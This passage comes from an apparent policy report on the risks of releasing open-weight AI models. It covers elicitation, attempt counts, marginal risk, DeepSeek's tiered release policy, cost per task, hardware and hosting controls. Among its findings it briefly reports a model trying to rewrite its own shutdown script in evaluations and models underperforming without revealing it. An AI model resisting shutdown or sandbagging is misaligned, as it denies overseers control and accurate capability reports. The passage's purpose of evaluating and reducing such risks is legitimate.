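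Scores can also be too low because of weak elicitation, when testers don't draw out a model's best performance. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) examined a security test that limited the number of messages a model could exchange. A model that reached the limit scored zero for the whole task, including the parts it had completed. Given enough messages, the two best open-weight models did at least as well as the two strongest closed ones. AISI says its tests probably underestimate open models slightly, because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

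Small details of scoring can matter. Reflection AI corrected its scoring after noticing that some models copied a dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, which made the scoring program treat clear answers as missing. On VCT, a refusal counts as a wrong answer, so testers should also measure an open model after training away its refusals. Models can also underperform without revealing it, as OpenAI reported in November 2026.

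Leaked test questions make a model look more dangerous than it is, while weak elicitation makes it look safer. The second error is worse for an open release and also hard to exclude. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes Anthropic's warning that it may soon be difficult or impossible to clearly rule out the next level of dangerous capability.

### The number of attempts

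Suppose a rule blocks the release of any model with at least a 50% chance of completing The Last Ones. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is:

1 − 0.9ᵏ

| Attempts allowed | Chance of at least one success | Release allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Yes |
| 5 | 41% | Yes |
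| 7 | 52% | No |
| 10 | 65% | No |
| 50 | 99.5% | No |

The model is the same in every row. Beam's fragment design results show the same effect with real scores. Beam passed 82.1% of single attempts but solved all ten problems at least once in three tries. Whether it fell below a 90% limit would depend on which figure the rule used.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that the thresholds in 12 developers' policies often relied on words such as "severe" without any measurable condition. Even if a developer reported every score honestly, outsiders might be unable to tell whether its model had crossed a threshold.

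The number of attempts a capability test should allow depends on the attack. Someone breaking into a network can usually tell whether an attempt has worked and try again, although failures may alert the defenders. A novice with three laboratory protocols may not know which is correct, and testing each could take weeks. A score based on the best of many attempts is therefore more realistic for hacking than for biology.

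Ten attempts also give only a rough idea of the success rate. One success in ten is consistent with a true rate from about 0.3% to 45%. If the true rate were 5%, ten attempts would all fail about 60% of the time, and the testers might report that the model couldn't do the task. At that rate, someone who made 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

This matters more for open weights because outsiders can keep writing better instructions, connecting new tools and giving the model more time for as long as they like. METR says it may take other people months to build the software that makes a model most useful. The developer of an open model therefore has to predict before release what people will be able to make it do years later.

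Developers can allow for this by leaving a safety margin. They could give the model far more tokens and attempts than usual, and count an attack as completed if the model gets most of the way through it. Nobody knows how large the margin should be, but the gains Heim and Koessler cite from improvements after pretraining suggest that a small one won't be enough.

### What a full assessment costs

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR, one of whose researchers helped run it. METR estimates that VCT cost about $0.4 million to create and that LAB-Bench, another biology test, cost $2.9 million. But testers can reuse a set of questions for every new model, while a trial needs people each time. METR considers the need for skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

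Time is also a serious problem. Companies usually have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and release, and four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. METR proposes running standard tests on every model and a large trial about twice a year to check what the scores mean. It acknowledges that the plan works only if a developer can change course after a bad result, so it doesn't suit open weights.

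Regulators can start with cheap screening tests for most models. AISI estimates that one run of The Last Ones costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so ten runs would cost less than $500 with either model. Staff time would add to this, but a regulator could still screen hundreds of models for less than the price of one laboratory trial.

Cheap screening is less useful for the leading open models, because nearly all of them would now fail a biology screen set at expert level and need the slower assessment. Testing several models in one trial would lower the cost per model, since METR says that most of a trial's costs are fixed and adding another model is straightforward. A developer could also offer its model as a closed service during the trial and publish the weights afterwards.

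Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 without its weights on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27, only 11 days later. UK AISI and CAISI published preliminary cyber results on July 23. A laboratory trial as long as Active Site's would have lasted until about September 10, even if participants had been ready to start on July 16.

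## Comparison with models already available

Releasing the weights of a model that scores alarmingly high on a biology or hacking test may add little risk if people can already download an equally capable model. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond that of existing models and tools. Judging it requires measuring at least the new model and whatever people would use without it.

### The 2024 framework

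Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a procedure. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps, which are easiest to follow with an example. Suppose the worry is that criminals with a foothold in a small company's network will use an open model to take over the rest of it. The assessors would:

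1. specify the threat, including who the attackers are and what they want
2. estimate the risk that exists without open models, since criminals already have hacking tools and closed chatbots
3. examine existing defenses, such as software updates and network monitoring
4. gather evidence of how much an open model adds to the risk
5. judge how hard it would be to defend against that addition
6. state their assumptions and how uncertain they are

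A demonstration that a model can write a convincing scam email means little without a comparison to the risk that already existed, because people wrote convincing scam emails long before. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons and found it insufficient to show how much risk open models added beyond that of older technology. They also found that some disagreements about misuse arose because researchers had examined different parts of the risk under different assumptions.

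In the *Recommendations* chapter of its July 2024 report, NTIA found that there was not enough evidence on marginal risk either to justify restricting model weights or to conclude that restrictions would never be appropriate.

*Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) points out that the procedure doesn't settle how much added risk is too much. The procedure's second and third steps use a world without open models as the baseline, whereas DeepSeek and the American company Thinking Machines have compared their new models with the strongest open models already available. That comparison is much easier to make, because testers can run both models on the same tasks, but its baseline changes whenever someone publishes a better model.

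### From a score to a difference

The formula for expected harm from deliberate misuse needs only a small change to measure marginal risk:

added harm = number of attempts × (success rate with the new model − success rate with the best existing option) × harm per success

If attackers complete each stage of the earlier four-stage attack 50% of the time using only the internet, 60% with the best published model and 70% with a new model, the whole attack succeeds about 6%, 13% and 24% of the time, respectively. The new model adds 18 percentage points compared with the internet alone, but only 11 compared with the model people can already download. The formula assumes that the release doesn't change the number of attempts, which may be wrong if the new model is cheaper or easier to use.

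A model's score can look very different when compared with those of models already available. Reflection AI's Beam easily beat the experts on the virology questions, so a release limit set at expert level would block it. But GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, scored slightly higher, so this test gives no evidence that releasing Beam would add to the existing risk.

A comparison can also cancel out some testing errors. If testers give both models poor tools, both scores will be too low, but the difference between them may still be about right. This works only if the testers put equal effort into both models.

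Reflection AI's small trial compared Beam, a candidate for release, with Kimi K3, an existing model. This is the right comparison for judging marginal risk, although the trial couldn't show how much either model helped.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a risk policy based on comparisons with models already available. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company will approve open weights separately from access through its website and API, so a model approved for the hosted service won't automatically be approved for download.

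DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Manipulation means persuading or deceiving people on a large scale, and loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek grades a model separately in each area and ignores its overall ranking. This is sensible, because a model with mediocre average scores can still lead in one dangerous skill, as Beam did on the pathogen test.

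| Tier | Ability in one risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Comparison with red lines, risk-reducing measures, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Committee approval, and a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines |

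A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable. The company takes its red lines from a framework by the Chinese safety group Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) describes five kinds of red line across the four areas, defined by where people use the model, who poses the threat and which ability makes the harm possible. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

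DeepSeek must test every candidate for open release without the safety filters of its hosted service. ChinaTechNews reports that in a Concordia AI evaluation published about a week earlier, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the provider's filters on and 40% with them off. But switching off the filters leaves the model's trained refusals in place, so such a test may still overstate its safety.

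Kimi K3's results show how the tiers would work for another company's model. In the simulated network attack, it got further than GLM-5.2 but not as far as the best American closed models, which would put it in L2 for cyberattacks. On the virology questions, it scored below GLM-5.2, which suggests L1. But the gap was smaller than the margin of error, so the two models might be equal. A cautious company would treat gaps that small as ties, which would put Kimi K3 in L2 for virology too.

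The closed reference is harder to measure because closed models may refuse dangerous test questions. If DeepSeek tests them through their public interfaces, it may therefore underestimate their capabilities. This error is on the safe side, because a lower closed reference makes a candidate more likely to be placed in L3.

A bigger weakness is that outsiders will have trouble checking the result. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits, and hasn't promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. DeepSeek does promise a statement with each model explaining which risks it assessed and why it chose to publish. The ethics committee has at least seven members from teams including management, safety, legal and product, and outside experts attend only by invitation (Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*).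 DeepSeek requires the people who evaluate models to be independent of those who manage releases, which helps, but the company still makes the final decision about its own product.

The policy's status is also unclear. 观察者网 found on December 4 that the document was no longer on DeepSeek's website, and described its contents from copies users had saved. A company that wanted others to rely on the policy would normally leave it online, though the removal doesn't prove that DeepSeek has abandoned it.

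### How Thinking Machines judged Inkling

Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's company, released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company made the full weights available at launch but held back those of a smaller version, Inkling-Small, until it had finished testing them. At the end of the month, Thinking Machines explained its decision to publish both in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026).

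Neither model was among the most capable, so the company mainly considered whether their weights would add "material incremental risk" beyond what existing open models posed. It used three kinds of evidence. Its own tests covered weapons and hacking, other misuse, and harmful requests in 17 languages using text, images and audio. Four outside organizations also tested Inkling before release: FAR.AI on weapons and cyber skills, Apollo Research on behavior such as scheming and sabotage, Scale AI on general misuse, and Handshake AI on the treatment of vulnerable users. Finally, the company fine-tuned the model to look for its worst-case abilities. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's earlier use of this method on gpt-oss.

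The company's own results for Inkling were in line with those of other open models, and it concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. Reflection AI's virology scores give this conclusion some outside support, since Inkling scored about as well as GLM-5.2.

But Thinking Machines also wrote that failing to advance the frontier of dangerous abilities is "important but not sufficient". A model no more skilled than its rivals can still make a harmful skill easier to use. The company therefore also considered how easily people could get and customize Inkling, and its ability to handle several kinds of input. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* calls it the first open model of about a trillion parameters to accept text, images and audio directly while handling a million tokens at once. Inkling therefore had no exact reference among earlier open models.

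This could matter in a laboratory, where the novices in the Active Site trial got more help from YouTube than from any single AI model. A model that can look at a photograph of a failed cell culture might help them more than another with the same score on written questions. Nobody has shown that Inkling provides this extra help, but it would not show up in a comparison of written answers alone.

Thinking Machines doesn't define "material" and describes its post as a general framework, not a complete release standard. For example, it hasn't yet decided what evidence should allow a model to move from monitored access to open weights. Its reasoning about Inkling is good but limited, and another company could use the same word to justify a much larger step.

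### How small steps add up

The most serious problem with marginal risk is that the reference can rise. The argument goes like this:

1. A developer may publish a model that adds only a little to what the best published model can do.
2. Nobody can recall published weights, so the new model becomes part of the reference for the next one.
3. "A little" is more than zero.
4. The rule doesn't limit the number of releases.
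5. Therefore, a series of permitted releases can reach a level that the rule would have blocked in a single step.

The argument depends on the tolerance in the third premise. If no new model could do better than the reference, the reference would never rise. But tests are too imprecise to enforce that rule, and neither DeepSeek nor Thinking Machines has adopted it. Thinking Machines allows additions that aren't material, and DeepSeek's L2 lets a model surpass the best open one if it meets the conditions. Developers who follow no rule can also raise the reference.

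Suppose a regulator permits any release that scores no more than five percentage points above the best published model on a test of the stages in a network attack. The published model completes each stage half the time. Attackers make 10,000 attempts a year, and each attack requires four stages.

| Release | Success at each stage | Gain over the reference | Successful attacks a year | Added by this release |
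|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting reference | 50% | – | 625 | – |
| First | 55% | 5 points | 915 | 290 |
| Second | 60% | 5 points | 1,296 | 381 |
| Third | 65% | 5 points | 1,785 | 489 |
| Fourth | 70% | 5 points | 2,401 | 616 |
| Fifth | 75% | 5 points | 3,164 | 763 |

Every release passes, but together they multiply the number of successful attacks by five. The regulator would have blocked a single model that jumped from 50% to 75%. Each release also adds more harm than the last, although the measured gain is the same, because improving each stage matters more when the other stages usually work. If the test had a margin of error of 9 points, as the virology questions do, the regulator might not notice a five-point gain.

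DeepSeek's upper reference, the best closed model, also changes over time. A model that equals it is in L3, but drops to L2 when a better closed model comes out, and to L1 after another company publishes a stronger open model. Later releases alone can therefore remove the requirement for a documented safety margin. This is reasonable if defenders have used the time to repair their software, but less so for biological weapons, where there may be nothing comparable to repair.

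### Three replies

One reply is to add a fixed red line. With a limit of 65% per stage, the regulator would permit the first three releases and stop the fourth, so successful attacks would level off at 1,785 a year. DeepSeek's policy works this way. The company must check any model that equals or beats the best open model against its red lines, so its own releases can't raise the open reference without that check.

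DeepSeek's tiers have a gap at L1. If another company publishes a model that is past a red line, DeepSeek can publish any weaker model without comparing it to the red line, even if that model is past the line too. Setting a red line also requires judging how much ability is dangerous in absolute terms, a difficult judgment that comparing models seemed to avoid.

Another response is to track cumulative risk. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's risk estimates must record both the cumulative and marginal contributions a model makes to a risk, along with the severity, likelihood and uncertainty. In the example, a regulator could compare each candidate with both the original 50% model and the latest one, and order a full study once the total gain passed 12 points, which would happen with the third release.

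With only one test, this amounts to another fixed threshold, at 62%. Its advantage is that the regulator doesn't have to know where serious danger begins, only how much change to accept before looking more closely. It also restores something like Kapoor and colleagues' baseline, which doesn't rise each time someone releases an open model. But recording a cumulative contribution won't restrain anyone unless it is capped.

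The last argument for using a baseline that moves as new models are released is that withholding a model does little to hinder attackers who can already download one with the same abilities, while it denies researchers and businesses its benefits. Competition strengthens this argument, since one company's restraint may not keep an ability out of circulation for long. *Red Lines* (2026), an American national security report, counts at least seven Chinese developers releasing highly capable systems with open weights.

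This is a good argument about models that only match those already available, but it doesn't cover slightly better models, which raise the baseline for later comparisons. It also applies only when the existing models can already be downloaded. If developers may also count models they expect rivals to publish, each can use the others as an excuse, and they may spread an ability that none of them would have released first.

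A candidate model can add to what attackers can do even if it scores exactly the same as the reference model. Suppose each model solves half of a set of hacking tasks. An attacker who tries both will solve 50% of the tasks if the models solve the same half, but 75% if their successes are independent. Real models probably fall in between, since many developers use similar data and methods. A tester can measure what the candidate adds by counting the tasks that it solves and the reference doesn't, which takes almost no extra work once both have been tested.

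### How far open models trail closed ones

Closed models usually acquire new abilities before open ones do, which gives governments some warning. In 2024, NTIA proposed that officials measure the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. Restrictions work best during that period, because an ability may be impossible to remove from circulation once it appears in an open model. For each risk, the agency wanted the government to choose early-warning indicators, thresholds and possible responses in advance.

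Open models are now only months behind closed ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) estimates from general benchmark scores that the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, is about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) gives a longer lag for cyber skills.

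The two estimates don't conflict, because they use different tests and dates. Epoch AI's estimate is more relevant to a decision about hacking risk, but even a single figure for cyber skills leaves out differences between kinds of task. AISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro suggest that open models may be further behind on sustained attacks than on isolated tasks.

Governments can gain more time to prepare by testing closed models before their public release. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of trusted organizations first so that they could prepare their defenses, and Thinking Machines recommends similar early access for defenders. Officials with early access would see a new ability before it appeared in any comparison of public models.

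Monitoring closed models does not reveal abilities that appear first in open ones. Open models are more likely to be first among specialized tools than among chatbots. NTIA discusses Evo, an open-weight model that works with DNA, RNA and proteins. A government watching only the leading closed chatbots could easily have missed it.

Open models' current lag of three to seven months behind closed ones may be enough time to fix known software flaws or run another round of tests, but it is far too short for ordinary legislation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect about 18 months after the legislature passed its first version. Open models could catch up with a new closed model more than twice in that time. NTIA's advice to set thresholds and responses in advance is therefore more useful now than when the agency gave it.

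## Cost per task and the hardware needed

Most people may not own enough hardware to run a published model that has dangerous abilities. A model that is expensive to run might therefore be safer to publish than a cheaper one with the same abilities. That depends on three easily confused quantities: the memory needed to load the weights, the computation needed to produce each token, and the money needed to complete a task.

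### Memory and arithmetic

To run a model at a reasonable speed, a computer has to hold all of its weights in memory:

memory = total parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes. The arithmetic depends on the active parameters instead:

operations per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Memory at 16 bits per parameter | 1,342 GB | 810 GB |
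| Memory at 8 bits | 671 GB | 405 GB |
| Memory at 4 bits | 335.5 GB | 202.5 GB |
| Operations per token | 74 billion | 810 billion |

DeepSeek-V3 needs about two thirds more memory than Llama but does roughly one eleventh of the arithmetic per token. Memory determines the minimum hardware needed to run a model, while arithmetic matters more to a company serving many customers from the same chips. Solaiman and colleagues list hosted prices with a similar gap, at $1.10 per million output tokens for V3 and $16 for Llama.

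A running model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. Solaiman and colleagues put the total at about 20% more than the weights alone. At 4 bits, that is 403 GB for V3 and 243 GB for Llama. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 GB of memory and cost about $25,000 when they wrote, so V3 would need six ($150,000) and Llama four ($100,000), plus servers to hold them. Their figure of 1.3 terabytes for V3 at 8 bits is actually the size of the 16-bit version, which wouldn't fit on the eight chips they recommend.

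For a single user, speed usually depends on how fast the computer can read the active weights from memory. At 4 bits per weight, V3 requires reading 18.5 GB per token and Llama 202.5 GB. A desktop computer with 512 GB of memory that reads 800 GB per second could therefore produce at most about 43 tokens per second with V3 and about four with Llama. V3 is more practical to run privately for anyone who can afford the memory, even though it has more parameters.

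### Quantization

Quantization means storing each parameter with fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so the software takes a small block of parameters, spaces 16 values evenly across their range and rounds each parameter to the nearest one. If the block runs from −0.8 to 0.7, the values are 0.1 apart and a parameter of 0.234 becomes 0.2. The software also stores the range of each block, which takes a little extra memory.

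The rounding errors partly cancel, because the network adds thousands of products at each step. At 8 bits the loss of quality is usually hard to detect, and DeepSeek trained V3 largely in an 8-bit format. At 4 bits the loss is usually small, though it varies with the model, the method and the task. Below 4 bits it tends to grow quickly. Developers can reduce the loss by training a model to work at low precision, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

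A drop in accuracy that looks negligible on short questions can matter in a long task. If quantization lowers a model's success rate at each step of a 32-step attack from 98% to 97%, its chance of completing the whole attack falls from 52% to 38%. Testers should therefore run long tasks on the full-precision model to find the worst case, and on a 4-bit version to see what someone with less hardware could do.

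Hosting companies don't all get the same results from the same weights. In August 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) launched an index that measures how much of an open model's accuracy each hosting service preserves.

### Cost per solved task

The memory and arithmetic a model needs don't show what it costs to complete a task, because a cheap model may need many attempts. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) combines price and success rate in one number.

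Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in earlier attempts. The user always makes a first attempt, and with probability 1 − p it fails and the user is back at the start. The expected number of attempts, n, therefore satisfies n = 1 + (1 − p)n, which gives n = 1/p. Multiplying by the cost of an attempt gives:

cost per solved task = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

The average cost of a solved task is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate, and it is infinite if the model never succeeds. A model that costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds 5% of the time needs 20 attempts on average, so a solved task costs $2.00. A model that costs $3.00 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time needs 1.25 attempts on average, so a solved task costs $3.75. The first model is cheaper to use, although a test with a single attempt would make it look nearly harmless.

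These are averages, and the cheap model's costs vary more. To be 95% sure of at least one success, a user has to budget $5.90 for 59 attempts with the cheap model. Two attempts with the expensive model cost $6.00 and give a 96% chance, so the cheap model saves almost nothing for a user who needs to be that confident of success.

The cheapest model also depends on the task. Erol and colleagues found that adding two-digit numbers cost about 400 times as much with OpenAI's o1 as with the small Llama-3.1-8B. On difficult competition mathematics, the average cost per problem was $2.85 with o1 and $15.33 with the Llama model, assuming that a human expert takes over wherever that is cheaper.

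An average success rate can hide large differences between tasks. A model that succeeds 5% of the time might have a 5% chance on every task, or it might always solve one task in twenty and never solve the rest. In the second case, retrying the other nineteen would waste money. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) gives an example in which half the tasks have a 90% success rate and half have 10%. After one attempt at each task, nine tenths of the unsolved tasks are those with a 10% success rate. Allowing a second attempt at the unsolved tasks raises the cost per completed task from 2 times the price of an attempt to about 2.5 times.

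Huang found the same pattern in recorded runs of OpenHands, a coding agent, on 500 software repair tasks. Raising the limit from one attempt to four increased the share of tasks completed from 59.7% to 70.0%, but the cost per completed task rose from $0.70 to $1.32. The extra tasks solved on the fourth attempt cost about $10 each.

A criminal who would accept any victim can move on after the first failure, but someone who wants to break into one particular company has to keep paying for retries, even when the task is hard. The simple formula with an average success rate therefore estimates the cost of indiscriminate attacks better than the cost of targeted ones.

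### When failures are hard to recognize

The formula also assumes that the user knows when an attempt has failed, which is more often true of hacking than of laboratory work. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, calculates what happens when the user relies on an imperfect checker, such as a software test or another AI model. If the model is right with probability p, and the checker accepts right answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, the share of accepted answers that are right is:

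tp ÷ (tp + f(1 − p))

More attempts make the checker more likely to accept an answer, but they don't raise the share of accepted answers that are right. If the checker accepts every right answer and one wrong answer in ten, only 34% of accepted answers are right with the $0.10 model, compared with 98% with the $3.00 model.

Acting on a wrong answer may then cost the user money, for example in wasted materials. The table shows the expected cost per solved task if the user discovers each mistake only after paying for it and then starts again.

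| Cost of acting on a wrong answer | $0.10 model, 5% success | $3.00 model, 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2.00 | $3.75 |
| $1 | $3.90 | $3.78 |
| $100 | $192 | $6.25 |
| $1,000 | $1,902 | $28.75 |

The expensive model becomes the cheaper choice once a mistake costs more than about 93 cents. The formula doesn't apply if the user never discovers the mistake, because the user then stops with a wrong answer.

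Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this problem in practice. They had models write short programs, checked them with the standard tests, then used much more thorough tests to find the faulty programs that had passed. Weaker models produced more of these, and in many cases a weak model could not match a single attempt by a strong one even with unlimited attempts. When faulty programs did harm, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, and it could be zero if a faulty program did more harm than a correct one did good.

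More checkers may not help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics test fooled at least six of eight AI judges. So cheap, unreliable models are most worrying for tasks where success is obvious and mistakes matter little.

### What open models cost to use

Artificial Analysis publishes the average cost of running each model on the tasks in its general capability index. The figures below are from July 2026. The memory column uses the formula above.

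| Model | Total parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 57 | $0.94 |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 377 GB | 51 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | 44 | $0.04 |

Among closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.04 per task and Claude Opus 4.8 cost $1.80. Size was a poor guide to cost. V4 Pro has twice as many parameters as GLM-5.2 but cost an eighth as much to use. Prices also fell quickly within the year. The programmer Simon Willison points to a chart that puts a later model, DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, at roughly $0.028 per task with a score of 50. Open models with similar or lower scores cost about ten times more.

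A user can change the cost considerably by changing how long the model reasons. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports a cost of $0.47 per task for GLM-5.2 at its maximum setting, about 50% more than the figure in the table.

These costs are per attempted task, so they include failures. Most of the tasks are ordinary office or technical work, and harmful tasks can have very different costs. On the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack, an attempt with GLM-5.2 cost almost forty times as much as one with V4 Pro, compared with eight times on the general index. A regulator interested in the cost of hacking would have to measure it on hacking tasks.

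### How quickly prices fall

Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the level. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of advanced science questions fell 40-fold a year. GPT-4 scored 33% in March 2023 at $37.50 per million tokens, and Microsoft's Phi 4, a small open-weight model, scored 53% in December 2024 at $0.12. Epoch AI warns that the fastest declines were recent and might not last. Its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* dates the data to between April 2023 and March 2025.

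These are prices per token, and newer models often write many more tokens per answer. *The Price of Progress* uses the price of running a whole test, and finds that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. This estimate is probably safer for planning. At that rate, an attack that costs $100,000 in computing today would cost between $1,000 and $4,000 in two years.

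Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, but that the prices of flagship models show almost no downward trend, because reasoning models cost 31.5 times as much as others on average. This is compatible with Epoch AI's finding, because Du follows the price of each new flagship, which can do more than the one before, while Epoch AI follows the price of a fixed ability. The price of a fixed ability matters more for a release decision, since weights downloaded today will still have at least the same abilities in two years.

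Prices could fall more slowly. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to use longer outputs, so users have to keep paying for the extra computation. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given level of ability still falls fast, and that the data behind Ord's argument are limited. A shortage of chips might matter more in the short term. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reported that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply.

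### How soon a home computer catches up

In August 2025 Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on one top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, with the best models of any kind. The card cost less than $2,500 and could match the performance of the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, the July 2025 version of Qwen3 30B-A3B scored 53 on the general index Artificial Analysis then used. Less than eight months earlier, OpenAI's o1 had scored 52.

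Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular tests, so the real delay may be somewhat longer. *How far behind are open models?* supports this with evidence about larger open models, which trail closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public tests but by 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on.

The delay may also have grown since 2025. Osman (2026) predicts in *The Desktop Frontier* that a single RTX 5090 will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in about 18 months. GLM-5.2 was some months behind the best closed models, so this would put home computers closer to two years behind the frontier. The card has 32 GB of memory and GLM-5.2 needs about 377 GB at 4 bits, so the new model would have to be about a twelfth of the size. Osman is an enthusiast for local AI, but the reduction in size this forecast requires is in line with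 the tenfold yearly reduction Puri measured among weaker models.

Even a delay of two years gives limited protection, because the published weights will outlast it.

### Are expensive models safer to release?

Hardware needs and high costs per task may limit misuse. Few people own six data-center chips, and anyone who uses a hosting service instead gives that company a chance to notice misuse. High costs also discourage harms that depend on volume. A criminal who earns ten cents from each scam message would lose money by spending a dollar to write it. Solaiman and colleagues list this deterrent as a benefit of charging for each output.

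An attacker can rent chips instead of buying them. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, the six needed to run DeepSeek-V3 would cost $360 for a 20-hour attack, compared with $150,000 to buy them. Cost is therefore a serious obstacle to running a large model privately every day but does little to prevent someone from using one for a weekend.

Others can also use an open model that is expensive to run to make a cheaper one. DeepSeek trained an 8-billion-parameter model on outputs from its much larger R1. In Epoch AI's data, the smaller model scores 61% on GPQA-Diamond, slightly above the 59.1% that DeepSeek reported for V3. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up about 4 GB. One science test doesn't show that the smaller model is as capable as V3 overall, but a release decision based on R1's hardware requirements would not have accounted for it.

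The cost argument is weakest for harms that need only one success. If an attempt to take over a company's network costs $100 and works one time in ten, a successful attack costs $1,000 on average, which is trivial compared with the millions of dollars that a single business fraud can bring in. For a well-funded group planning an attack with mass casualties, skill, materials and the risk of getting caught would matter far more than the computing bill.

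If a model is expensive to run, fewer people are likely to misuse it at first, but that is a poor reason to publish one with dangerous abilities. Low cost is more useful as a sign of higher risk. If two models can do the same harmful task and one does it for a hundredth of the price, the cheaper one could lead to more attempts even though its test score is no higher.

### Hosting companies and chip controls

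A company that hosts an open model can monitor and restrict its customers much as the developer of a closed model can. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, report that one such host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. Oversight of a few large hosts could therefore reach many ordinary users of open models, including careless criminals.

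A cloud company that only rents out chips has a harder job, because it usually can't see what its customer asks the model. It can check the customer's identity, and Ansari discusses proposals to require this. These checks work best for training runs, which involve a few large customers and long bookings, but a weekend rental of six chips looks like any other small job. Closely monitoring individual requests would also intrude on the privacy of legitimate users.

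Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor or control models while they are running and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. None was adequate against a state-level operator running its own service. Filters that a host runs separately can keep working after a user fine-tunes the model, but hosts can monitor only the users who choose their service.

Governments can also try to control the hardware. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its closed models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. Officials can't cut off access this way once people have downloaded a model. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks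 of open weights if governments apply them at the right points.

Export controls on chips might limit how many copies of a model a hostile organization can run. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center. That gap could matter to a government that wanted to run very many AI agents at once. It would make little difference to a small group, which needs only a few chips. The older Nvidia and Apple chips in Puri's simulations were also not under export controls.

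A chip rule that counted only arithmetic speed would overlook hardware that is especially good at running large models, including mixture-of-experts models like DeepSeek-V3, which need a lot of memory but relatively little arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The higher figure reflects memory and communication between chips.

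## How easily the weights can be fine-tuned

The cost of running a model is a property of the model as its developer published it. But anyone with the weights can train them further, so a developer has to consider both what the model can do at release and what people could turn it into.

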